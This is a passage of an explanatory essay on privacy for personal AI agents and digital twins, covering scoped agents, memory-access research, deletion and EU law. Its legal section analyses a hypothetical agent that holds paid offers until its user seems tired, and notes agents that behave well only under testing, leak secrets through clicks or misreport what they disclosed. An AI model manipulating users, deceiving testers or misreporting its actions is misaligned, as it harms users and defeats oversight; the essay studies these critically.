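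In the online discussion of the essay, one skeptic objected that ordinary computers can't run the best open-weight models, so most people would need the cloud anyway. An attacker who shut down or hacked the servers could then remove everyone's protection at once, or turn it against them. Attestation would partly address this, since a user's device should reject a server running altered software, but it wouldn't help if the server went offline.

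Another participant thought securing protected servers was difficult but achievable, and hoped that competition between providers would raise standards. A third proposed keeping everything personal in software that the user owns and treating the AI model as a replaceable part. This resembles Schneier's separate data store and would avoid the problem of storing a twin's weights. Branwen would object that text added to a standard model's prompt can't capture a person well enough.

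One reader predicted that employers would ban the twin for work, leaving startup founders and rich retired technologists as its main customers.

### How the arrangements compare

None of these arrangements hides what the agent's actions reveal, because a shop can still see which machines the agent rejects. They differ more in how they deal with the other threats:

| Arrangement | Provider | Thief | Court | Buyer of the company |
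|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model at home, hosted AI | Can read whatever each request contains | Gets only logs from the provider, but malware at home can take the whole model | Can order the provider to produce logs and Ines to produce files | Gets the logs, but not the stored model |
| Model and AI at home | Sees nothing | Can take everything with malware or by stealing an unlocked computer | Can order Ines to produce files or approve a search of her home | Gets nothing |
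| Server the provider can't read | Can't read the data unless the hardware or software fails, or the provider changes the software | Gets encrypted data from the server, but malware on Ines's device may still get in | Gets little from the provider, but can still order Ines to produce data | Gets encrypted data, but could change the software later |

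## Limiting what each task can draw on

Ines's agent has to open her user model to do any work, wherever she keeps it. Encrypting the model or storing it at home doesn't limit how much of it the agent loads when buying a washing machine. If the agent loads the whole model, a mistake or a hidden instruction on a product page could expose all of it.

### Scoped agents

A scoped agent has only the authority and the part of the user model that it needs for one kind of task. Ines's shopping agent might know her taste in appliances, her address and her Saturday deadline, and hold a payment card with a €400 limit. If an attacker took it over, they could spend €400 and learn where she lives, but they couldn't read her medical records or move her pension.

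In the online discussion of *Guardian Angels*, one participant proposed dividing a digital twin in this way into "partials", a term based on an idea of the science fiction writer Greg Bear. The participant compared each partial's authority to a limited power of attorney, which lets someone act for another person only in certain matters. Ines's legal partial could settle her dispute with her neighbor, but she would need a separate shopping partial to buy a washing machine. She would remain responsible for what each partial did.

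The participant argued that a full copy would be an extremely valuable target for thieves because it would need its owner's passwords and papers. Courts already accept human proxies, so they might accept a limited digital proxy more readily than a full copy. Even if they never do, Ines's bank could enforce some of the same limits through her account permissions.

Giving an agent a narrow task protects her only if the agent can't search the rest of her stored memories. *ShardMemo* (2026) points out that a memory can be relevant to a task and still be off limits. A note about her father's recent operation might explain why a delivery is urgent, but the shopping agent doesn't need it. The paper proposes applying the access rules before the search starts, because a program that ranks memories by relevance can make mistakes.

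### Releasing only the facts a task needs

Even an agent with limited access to data has to decide what to tell a particular shop. Much of the research on this decision uses the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which defines a privacy violation as a flow of information that breaks the norms of its social setting. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on the type of information, whom it concerns, who sends it, who receives it, and the purpose or conditions of sharing it. Ines's agent could reasonably tell a delivery company that she has a bad back, so that the driver carries the machine upstairs, but telling an advertiser would be a violation.

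AI models often misjudge which personal details to share. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) gave models the memories of ten invented people, averaging 147 personal details each, and had them write messages to recipients such as landlords and loan officers. A detail counted as a violation if, in five attempts at each of about 45 tasks, the model revealed it even once where it didn't belong. The study also measured completeness, the share of necessary details that the model included.

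| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-4o protected the most details but also left out more necessary ones than any other model. The models usually identified the relevant area of life but not which details within it were needed. GPT-5, for example, gave a financial aid office 81.7% of the financial details the office needed, along with some it didn't need. Telling models to be careful about privacy made them share nearly everything or nearly nothing.

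Small risks also add up. If an agent has a 1% chance of wrongly revealing a certain fact in each task, the chance that it does so at least once in 100 independent tasks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. In the experiment, GPT-5's violation rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, with each task attempted once.

These models date from 2025, and training can help. *It Takes Two* (2026) describes a small model that kept violations below 5% over 48 tasks on the same benchmark after special training, compared with about 26% before. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that ordinary, harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's ability to tell necessary memories from inappropriate ones. This is a concern for a digital twin that trains on its user's data every day.

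Keeping a fact away from the model is safer than asking the model not to use it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes how a memory can leave a statistical trace in a model's output even if the output never mentions it. The browser agents that Shahriar and colleagues tested had instructions to keep secrets but still revealed them through their clicks.

Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, built a filter that keeps facts away from the model. The agent labels each memory with its audience, meaning the people who were present when the agent recorded it. It uses the memory in a later conversation only if

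V ⊆ A,

which means that everyone in the current conversation (V) belongs to the memory's audience (A). If Ines discussed her budget in a group chat with her sister and parents, the agent could bring it up with her sister alone, but not once a shop's agent had joined. If the software can't tell who is present, it allows only public memories. Ordinary code applies the rule before the AI model reads anything, so a clever message can't persuade the model to ignore it.

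In tests on 10,000 invented conversation histories, no forbidden memory got past the filter to the model in 200,000 attempts. A search without the filter let forbidden memories through 82% of the time. The filtered search also found more of the memories the agent was allowed to use, because forbidden ones no longer took up places in the results.

The perfect score is limited evidence that the rule is secure. An earlier test in Liu's *Authorization Before Context* (2026) also found no leaks in 79 scenarios, but Liu notes that this result follows from the design and doesn't measure resistance to attacks. The rule would fail if someone impersonated a member of the audience, and it doesn't stop the agent's choices from revealing information.

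If applied strictly, the rule would also stop Ines's agent, when it bargained with a shop, from using anything she had told it in private. She could approve each fact for that shop, but then she would be answering the questions she had hoped to leave to the agent.

### Learning from the user's earlier choices

An agent can ask less often if it learns from the user's past decisions about privacy. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, December 2025) presents ARIEL, a system that shares data only when an earlier decision implies that the user would agree. If Ines once gave a bank her full social security number to open an account, ARIEL would share part of the number with the same bank for the same purpose.

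ARIEL works in three steps:

1. An AI model ranks types of data by how sensitive they are to the user, and recipients by how much the user trusts them. It also ranks senders and the purposes and conditions of sharing. It bases the rankings on the user's past decisions and fills gaps with general norms.
2. When a request arrives, the system looks for past requests that differ from it in only one respect, such as the recipient.
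3. Fixed rules then compare the two. An approval carries over to less sensitive data or a more trusted recipient, and a refusal carries over to more sensitive data or a less trusted one. If several past decisions apply, the majority wins. If none applies or the vote is tied, ARIEL asks the user.

Flemings and colleagues tested this on surveys in which people had judged whether sharing data from voice assistants or from schools and universities was acceptable. For each person, the system saw 60 judgments and predicted ten others. These are the results for GPT-5 on the education survey. The F1 score falls when the system approves requests the person would refuse, or fails to approve ones the person would approve.

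| Method | F1 score for approvals | Requests decided, out of 3,020 |
|---|---|---|
| AI model's general sense of privacy | 62.9% | 3,020 |
| AI model with the person's past decisions | 74.0% | 3,020 |
| The same, with permission to abstain | 74.4% | 2,961 |
| ARIEL | 84.8% | 1,603 |

ARIEL scored 84.8%, compared with 74.4% for the model that could abstain, which closed 40.6% of the gap to a perfect score. With a small model, Gemma 3 4B, the score rose more, from 63.4% to 80.4%.

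Most of GPT-5's gain with ARIEL came from leaving difficult requests to the user. On the 1,603 requests that ARIEL decided, the AI model with past decisions scored 82.0%, 2.8 points less than ARIEL. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, ARIEL left 1,203 of 5,000 voice assistant requests and 1,339 of 3,020 education requests (44%) undecided. A person who had to answer that many education requests might start approving them without reading, but the AI model that could abstain rarely did so when it lacked enough information.

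Some errors would be hard to avoid. In a sample of 20 errors, ten came from wrong rankings, often because someone such as a housemate had appeared only once or twice in the person's past decisions. Another five occurred because people contradicted themselves.

The system also relies on requests being honest. A shop that knew the rules could ask for a series of slightly less sensitive facts, each covered by an earlier approval.

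### Caps on questions

Limiting how many questions a counterparty may ask limits how many facts it can collect. Suppose a user model consists of 20 yes-or-no traits, such as whether Ines pays extra for a guarantee. Suppose also that half of all people have each trait, and that knowing one trait doesn't help predict another. There are then 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally likely profiles.

Each yes-or-no answer rules out half of the remaining profiles. If the agent gives each counterparty only five answers, a shop still faces 2¹⁵, or 32,768, profiles. But shops that ask different questions can combine their answers:

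| Counterparties sharing answers | Answers in total | Profiles left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 32,768 |
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 15 | 32 |
| 4 | 20 | 1 |

One seller could get around a per-counterparty cap by opening four accounts, and four shops could do so without conspiring if they sent their data to the same analytics company. The agent could instead set one cap for all counterparties together, but then one shop that asks too many questions could use up the answers an honest one needs.

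Real traits are also correlated, so one answer helps a shop guess others. Suppose the 20 traits form five groups of four, and in each group, three traits each match the fourth 90% of the time. A shop that asks about the fourth trait in every group learns five traits and would guess an average of 13.5 of the other 15 correctly. It would get 18.5 of the 20 right, compared with 12.5 if the traits were independent.

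Some indirect evidence suggests that people's differences overlap like this. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) examined small add-ons trained separately for different users, and found that patterns learned from some users captured much of what training had changed for others. But when Ahn and colleagues studied survey answers, their best method accounted for only about 15% of the differences between people, so real correlations may help a shop less than in this example.

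Some traits are also more valuable than others. An appliance seller may care only about how much Ines will pay for a guarantee and whether she rushes before deadlines, and it might learn both with five questions.

Capping the number of answers doesn't limit how much information each one contains. If the agent picks one washing machine from a list of 32, that choice can reveal as much as five yes-or-no answers. UMPeek recovered a good deal of information from commercial memory services with three requests per test. Caps can slow down a stranger who asks many questions but are much less effective against a seller who knows which question to ask.

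The agent's own programs need limits too, in case an attacker takes one over. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for agents' memory operations, limits each request to 1,000 memories but doesn't limit the number of requests. A compromised program with the right identifier could therefore copy everything the agent had stored. The paper lists a budget for each agent as a planned improvement.

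### Expiry and deletion

Some facts are useful only for a while. Ines's agent could delete the dates of her parents' visit the Monday after, so that a thief who broke in later wouldn't find them. Estimates of her habits don't have such an obvious end date. The agent could drop any estimate that no recent decision had confirmed, but the most accurate ones would survive, and those are the most useful to an adversary.

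An agent may also act on information that its user has withdrawn. Suppose Ines once let her agent spend €1,000 without asking, then lowered the limit to €200. Many memory systems keep the old rule and mark it as invalid. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five systems, mostly with workplace rules, and found that none enforced withdrawals in every case.

Two of the systems returned the withdrawn rule and ranked it above its replacement, although one did so only after the researchers turned off a filter. Agents using these two systems acted on the withdrawn rule in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling the agents to ignore outdated rules reduced this only to 37.2%, because nothing in the text showed which rule was outdated. When software removed withdrawn rules before the agents read the text, the rate fell to zero.

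Deleting a fact completely also means finding everything the agent derived from it. Chen and colleagues, who had recovered deleted codes from summaries, found that they could prevent this by rewriting the summary, deleting it or blacking out the code. A decision-process model is harder to clean up, because each conclusion may depend on hundreds of records. If Ines deletes the receipt for the vacuum cleaner she returned, the agent should recalculate its estimate of how much she pays to avoid returns. It can do that only if it tracked which records the estimate came from.

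Removing what a model has learned about someone from its trained weights is even harder. Each training example slightly changes many of the model's numbers, and later examples change the same numbers again. No single number records that Ines rushes before deadlines, so nobody can find one to erase. The most reliable remedy is to retrain the model without her data, which is expensive for a large model that has learned from thousands of people.

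Methods called machine unlearning take less computation, and adjust a trained model so that it no longer gives the unwanted information. But a model can stop giving an answer without having lost the information. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, asked models for information they were supposed to have forgotten, and found that how much they had forgotten varied substantially with the language and script used. A twin that no longer described Ines's habits in English might still describe them in another language.

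Designers can make deletion easier by keeping each person's training separate. In *Separable Expert Architecture* (2026), the shared model contains nothing about individual users. Everything specific to one user, including a personal LoRA, is in a package of about 2 to 5 megabytes that the provider can delete. This would let Ines remove herself completely, but she couldn't delete one fact on its own, since the LoRA mixes together everything it learned about her. To do that, she would have to retrain it on only the records she wanted to keep.

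None of these methods affects a copy that a thief already has. A legal right to erasure wouldn't help much either if nobody could find the thief.

### Logs the user can inspect

Ines can check a log to see which memories her agent used, what it sent, to whom and why. Separate software should write the log, because Shahriar and colleagues found that an agent's own account of what it disclosed can be wrong.

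Liu's system saves the exact text the AI model received, the source of each memory in it, and the reason the rule allowed each memory in. ARIEL can trace a decision to the earlier choice and the rule behind it. If ARIEL shared Ines's phone number because she had once given it to a restaurant, she could see that and correct it.

The log should also group disclosures by recipient. A shop's six questions about guarantees may look harmless one at a time, but together they suggest that it is measuring how much Ines fears a breakdown. Salha-Galvan and Xu recommend that privacy audits examine whole series of interactions for this reason. Few people would read every entry, so the software could alert her to unusual patterns, though only after the shop had its answers.

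A detailed log creates another risk, because years of records about what the agent looked up and decided would help a thief build a new model of Ines. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), which describes an agent for phones, recommends protected logs and explicit limits on how long backups last. Logs are also less informative about a trained twin, because they can record what someone asked it and what it answered, but not which of Ines's messages led to the answer.

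### What scoping takes away

To act well for Ines, an agent has to use what it knows about her. The limit that Talebirad and colleagues put on personalization also applies to each task. The less of her history the agent may use, the less it can tailor its actions to her. Withholding irrelevant information does no harm, but designers can't always tell in advance what will be relevant.

Limiting what each task can draw on most weakens a decision-process model, which is useful because it connects different areas of life. Suppose Ines rushed her decisions about a rental contract, a job offer and a birthday present, each two days before a deadline. An agent that had seen all three could predict that she would also rush buying a washing machine, and warn her. If separate agents handled her housing, work and shopping, each would have seen only one rushed decision, which isn't enough evidence of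 a habit.

Liu's rule leads to the same problem. When the agent draws a conclusion from several memories, only people in the audience of every one of those memories may see it, so the more areas of life a conclusion draws on, the fewer conversations the agent can use it in. If the agent inferred Ines's haste from separate conversations with her landlord, her boss and her sister, it could use that conclusion only with Ines herself.

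Splitting memories into compartments can also make them harder to understand. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) gives an example from the CIMemories data, in which one memory names a man and later ones call him only "he". If a later memory that mentions his girlfriend is stored in a different compartment from the one with his name, an agent may be unable to identify him.

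How much scoping reduces an agent's usefulness depends on how finely designers apply it. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) cites a finding by Cerruti and colleagues that withholding whole records can reduce legitimate use of memory by up to 40 points. The paper proposes instead judging each claim by its source and intended use. An agent could then repeat a product page's description of a guarantee, but not treat the page's statement that "the customer has agreed to pay" as Ines's permission.

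Limiting what an agent can draw on may make it only slightly worse at routine purchases. When Ye and colleagues added people's decision procedures to their digital twins, overall accuracy did not significantly improve, so a shopping agent with a good preference profile might do nearly as well as one with the full model. The links between areas of life probably matter more for unusual decisions, such as whether to take a job in another city, which involves the user's finances, health and family at once.

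A compromise would be to keep the full model in one protected place and have it send each scoped agent instructions without the reasons for them. The shopping agent might receive only "at most €400, one-year guarantee, delivery by Friday". Someone who took over that agent would learn those three requirements, but not that Ines panics before deadlines or trusts her sister more than reviews.

The full model would still be a target, and the shopping agent would struggle with cases that the instructions didn't cover, such as an excellent machine for €410. It would have to query the full model, and the answer would reveal a little more about her to the agent and perhaps to the shop.

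## Legal duties and user rights

Technical limits can keep much of Ines's user model away from shops and thieves, but the platform provider may lawfully hold all of it. The law determines what the provider may do with it. Suppose Ines lives in the European Union, which has detailed rules on personal data and manipulation by AI.

### Inferences as personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person. That includes Ines's receipts and almost certainly the estimate that she takes the first adequate machine when a deadline is close, even though she never told anyone this and it could be wrong. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam paper were the candidate's personal data, because personal data includes opinions about a person as well as facts.

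A digital twin's weights are a harder case because no single number in them describes Ines. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body that brings together Europe's privacy regulators, concluded that a model can't count as anonymous if its purpose is to provide information about the people whose data trained it. Its example was a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to imitate that person. A twin trained to imitate Ines's decisions fits this description well.

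Ines can therefore ask the provider for a copy of her data, including inferences about her, and the provider normally has a month to reply. It can sometimes withhold trade secrets. If the agent infers a habit from her old chats only when needed, the provider has no stored record of that habit to give her.

A user has a stronger right to an explanation when software alone makes a decision with serious effects. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the customer could demand an understandable explanation of how her data had led to the result. Choosing when to show someone an ad probably doesn't have serious enough effects to trigger this right.

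### Objection, erasure and portability

Ines can stop the provider from profiling her for direct marketing without giving a reason. If it uses her data for another purpose on the basis of "legitimate interest", she can object, and it must stop unless it has compelling grounds. But she can't object to processing that the provider needs to fulfil its contract with her. An agent needs some model of its user to do its job, so she might have to close her account to stop that modelling.

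A successful objection can also lead to erasure. On October 1, 2026, Advocate General Laila Medina, who advises the Court of Justice, gave an opinion in the case of a man who had left the Catholic Church and wanted his details removed from a baptismal register. The Diocese of Ghent had crossed them out but left them readable. Medina concluded that he could seek erasure unless the Church had compelling grounds to keep the details, and that erasure would mean obscuring whatever identified him, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The opinion doesn't bind the court. If the court agrees, providers may have trouble defending agents that mark a stored record as deleted but keep its text.

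The right to portability lets Ines move the data she provided to another service. Regulators take this to include records of her activity, such as her orders, but not the provider's inferences about her. She could therefore take ten years of messages to a rival agent, but not the estimate that she pays 15% extra to avoid returns. The separate data store that Schneier proposes would include such inferences, and perhaps the weights of a personal model.

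Portability makes it easier to leave a provider, but every transfer creates another copy to protect. The old provider can keep its copy until Ines also asks for erasure, and a thief who got into her account could export her data too. A provider could reduce the risk of theft by delaying large exports for a day and alerting her on another device.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. Member states' governments agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). As of late November 2026, the European Parliament still had to adopt its own position, so none of the changes was law.

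One change concerns pseudonymized data, in which a code replaces the person's name. The governments would keep the definition of personal data but add an article on when such data falls under it. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the same data could be personal for the company that holds the key to the codes but not for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. The Commission's original proposal would have changed the definition. The EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* strongly urged lawmakers to reject that change because it would significantly narrow what the law protects.

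Suppose the provider sold a shop a model of Ines labeled "customer 48213". The shop might have no way to learn her name, but it could still steer her choices whenever her agent used that code. If courts decided that the model was not personal data when held by the shop, she would have no GDPR rights against the shop. Her lawyer could argue that a shop that can single her out has already identified her, or that the model is detailed enough to reveal who she is.

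Another proposed article would make it easier to process personal data for AI without consent. Austrian privacy activist Max Schrems warns that it could let companies personalize advertising without the consent they now need, as long as they used AI for it, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. Ines would then have to object to this use of her data, whereas today the company has to ask her first.

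The governments would also give companies 96 hours to report a data breach, up from 72, and require a report only when the breach is likely to cause a high risk to people. The theft of a decision-process model should meet that standard, though a company might argue that a file of shopping habits doesn't.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* divides the main ban, in Article 5(1)(a), into four conditions, all of which must hold:

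- Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behavior substantially, or have that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have made.
- The result causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

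Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that exploit people's weaknesses due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban also applies only where the harm is significant. Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the bans mean.

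The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on July 27, left both bans unchanged. It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also made the AI Office, part of the Commission, solely responsible for supervising most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The AI Office would generally supervise an OpenAI agent running on an OpenAI model, while national authorities would supervise a shop that used someone else's AI to steer customers.

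No fine under either manipulation ban is publicly known. The investigations mentioned in Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* concern AI-generated sexualized images.

### An agent that waits until its user is tired

Suppose a shop pays the provider of Ines's agent for each sale of a washing machine that costs €40 more than an equally good one. The agent waits to make the offer until it infers from her typing mistakes and the late hour that she is tired. Its model puts her chance of accepting at 20% in the morning and 30% when she is tired.

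The technique probably meets the second condition. The Commission counts exploiting "situational factors" that make people easier to influence towards this condition, and tiredness is one such factor. It also gives the similar example of a hidden system that reads consumers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. The ban can apply even if the provider did not intend this, for instance if the agent learned the timing in training because it increased sales.

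The third condition is harder to prove. If everyone who would buy in the morning would also buy when tired, a third of the late-night sales come from people who would have refused in the morning. Nobody can tell whether Ines is one of them. But the Commission doesn't require proof that the distortion has happened, only enough evidence that the system is likely to cause it. It normally considers the effect on an average person in the targeted group, but for highly personalized manipulation it would also consider the effect on a particular individual.

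The fourth condition would probably keep the ban from applying to this case, because losing €40 is not a significant harm to most people. If the agent produced 100,000 extra sales this way, buyers would lose €4 million in total, and the Commission does consider how many people a practice affects. But it also expects the effect on each individual to be significant. Ines's losses could still add up to a significant harm if the agent did this to her every week for years.

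| What the agent does | Whether Article 5 probably bans it |
|---|---|
| Sells a tired Ines a machine for €40 too much | No, because the harm is too small |
| Sells her a loan she can't afford, at the same hour | Yes, under the main ban |
| Sells an older user with declining memory insurance they don't need | Yes, under the ban on exploiting weaknesses, if the loss is significant |
| Holds the offer until she has slept | No, because this helps her decide |

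The ban on exploiting weaknesses wouldn't help Ines in the first case. The Commission doesn't count conditions that anyone may experience, such as loneliness, as a "specific" social or economic situation, and tiredness is at least as common as loneliness.

Other laws have lower thresholds. EU consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive sales practices without requiring significant harm. The GDPR requires companies to use personal data fairly, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that this duty applies even when the AI Act's conditions aren't met. Ireland's privacy regulator has already enforced this duty against TikTok, after finding that it used deceptive design to nudge children towards public settings. TikTok is challenging the finding in court. A complaint about Ines's washing machine would therefore have a better chance under consumer or privacy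 law than under the AI Act's ban.

### A duty of loyalty

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposes broader duties in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). He compares online companies with doctors and lawyers, who learn their clients' secrets and could easily misuse them. The law treats these professionals as fiduciaries, who must act in their clients' interests. Balkin would give online companies duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though less demanding ones than a doctor's. They could still earn money from data, but they couldn't win users' trust and then use the data against them. He also wants the duties to bind anyone who later receives the data, which would help protect users if the provider went bankrupt and sold its business.

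Lina Khan and David Pozen object in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that directors of American companies already owe duties to shareholders. A company that depends on targeted advertising makes more money by learning more about its users and influencing them, so it can't be loyal to both users and shareholders. Khan and Pozen also argue that the information fiduciary proposal would leave this business model and the companies' market power in place, and could distract lawmakers from reforms that would change them.

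Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors must obey the law even when doing so costs shareholders money. If a statute required loyalty to users, shareholders couldn't demand that directors break it. Companies whose profits depended on manipulating users would have to change how they made money, and lawmakers could still use competition law against them.

This answers the legal point about shareholders, but a company would still profit from any breach that nobody noticed. The duty's effect on the business model would also depend on how strictly courts applied it.

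Loyalty is easier to define for a personal agent than for a social network because Ines gives her agent a task, while people may disagree about which post a network should show her next. Suppose the agent ranks machines by V + wF, where V is a machine's value to Ines, F is the seller's fee, and w is the weight given to that fee. Loyalty requires w to be zero unless she has knowingly agreed otherwise. The provider could still cheat by overestimating V for machines whose sellers pay, so a court would have to examine the estimates of V too.

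In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt applies ideas from the law that governs human agents, including their duty of loyalty, to AI agents. Kolt warns that monitoring, penalties and other usual ways of keeping human agents honest may work poorly on software that acts very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret. In *Combodied Agents* (2026), Ding, Wang and colleagues propose a design that would make some disloyalty harder. The agent would model the user only as far as an agreed purpose requires, the user could correct the model, and designers would not count engagement or dependence as success.

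In the United States, senators first introduced the Data Care Act, which would impose duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality on online companies, in 2018, but Congress has not passed it. Some states have narrower rules:

- California's privacy law covers inferences about a person's preferences and behavior, and the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that companies must generally disclose them on request.
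- Utah has barred providers of mental health chatbots since 2025 from using what people type to choose which products to advertise to them.
- Texas has banned AI systems that deliberately encourage self-harm, violence or crime since January 2026.

Utah's rule comes closest to a duty of loyalty because it limits how a company can profit from what users confide, but it wouldn't cover a shopping agent.

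### Who could detect a breach

Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation of the AI Act can complain to the authorities, but Ines would have little reason to suspect one. She wanted a washing machine, her agent found an adequate one, and she agreed to buy it, with no way to see what the agent would have offered her in the morning.

She couldn't easily find out by keeping records either. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 20% and 30%, she would need almost 600 comparable offers, half made in the morning and half when she was tired. At two offers a month, that would take about 25 years. A regulator with the records of a few thousand users could run the same comparison in an afternoon.

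The regulator would need to know when the agent found each offer, when it showed the offer to the user, what it had inferred about the user at the time, and who paid to promote the offer. Late-night offers alone would prove little, since many people shop after work. It would be much stronger evidence if the agent showed unpaid offers immediately but held back paid ones until users were tired. The best evidence might be the provider's own experiments, if it had shown offers at random times to measure which times sold best.

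The AI Office can demand information from the providers it supervises and inspect them remotely or on site, but it needs a reason to investigate. That reason could come from employees, or from outside researchers who test an agent with invented users that differ only in how tired they seem. However, an agent might behave well only while someone is testing it, which the Commission lists as an example of a deceptive technique.

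Users could also pool the data they obtain through access requests. A proposed GDPR change would let companies refuse requests as excessive if a person sent many similar ones purely to cause harm. If members of a consumer group each sent one request to investigate suspected manipulation, they should be able to show a legitimate purpose.

Privacy protections can make violations harder to detect. If an agent runs on a server that the provider can't read and that deletes each request, the provider may have no records to give a regulator. The evidence would then have to come from logs on users' devices. A consumer group could collect these from volunteers, but it would have to protect the logs from theft.
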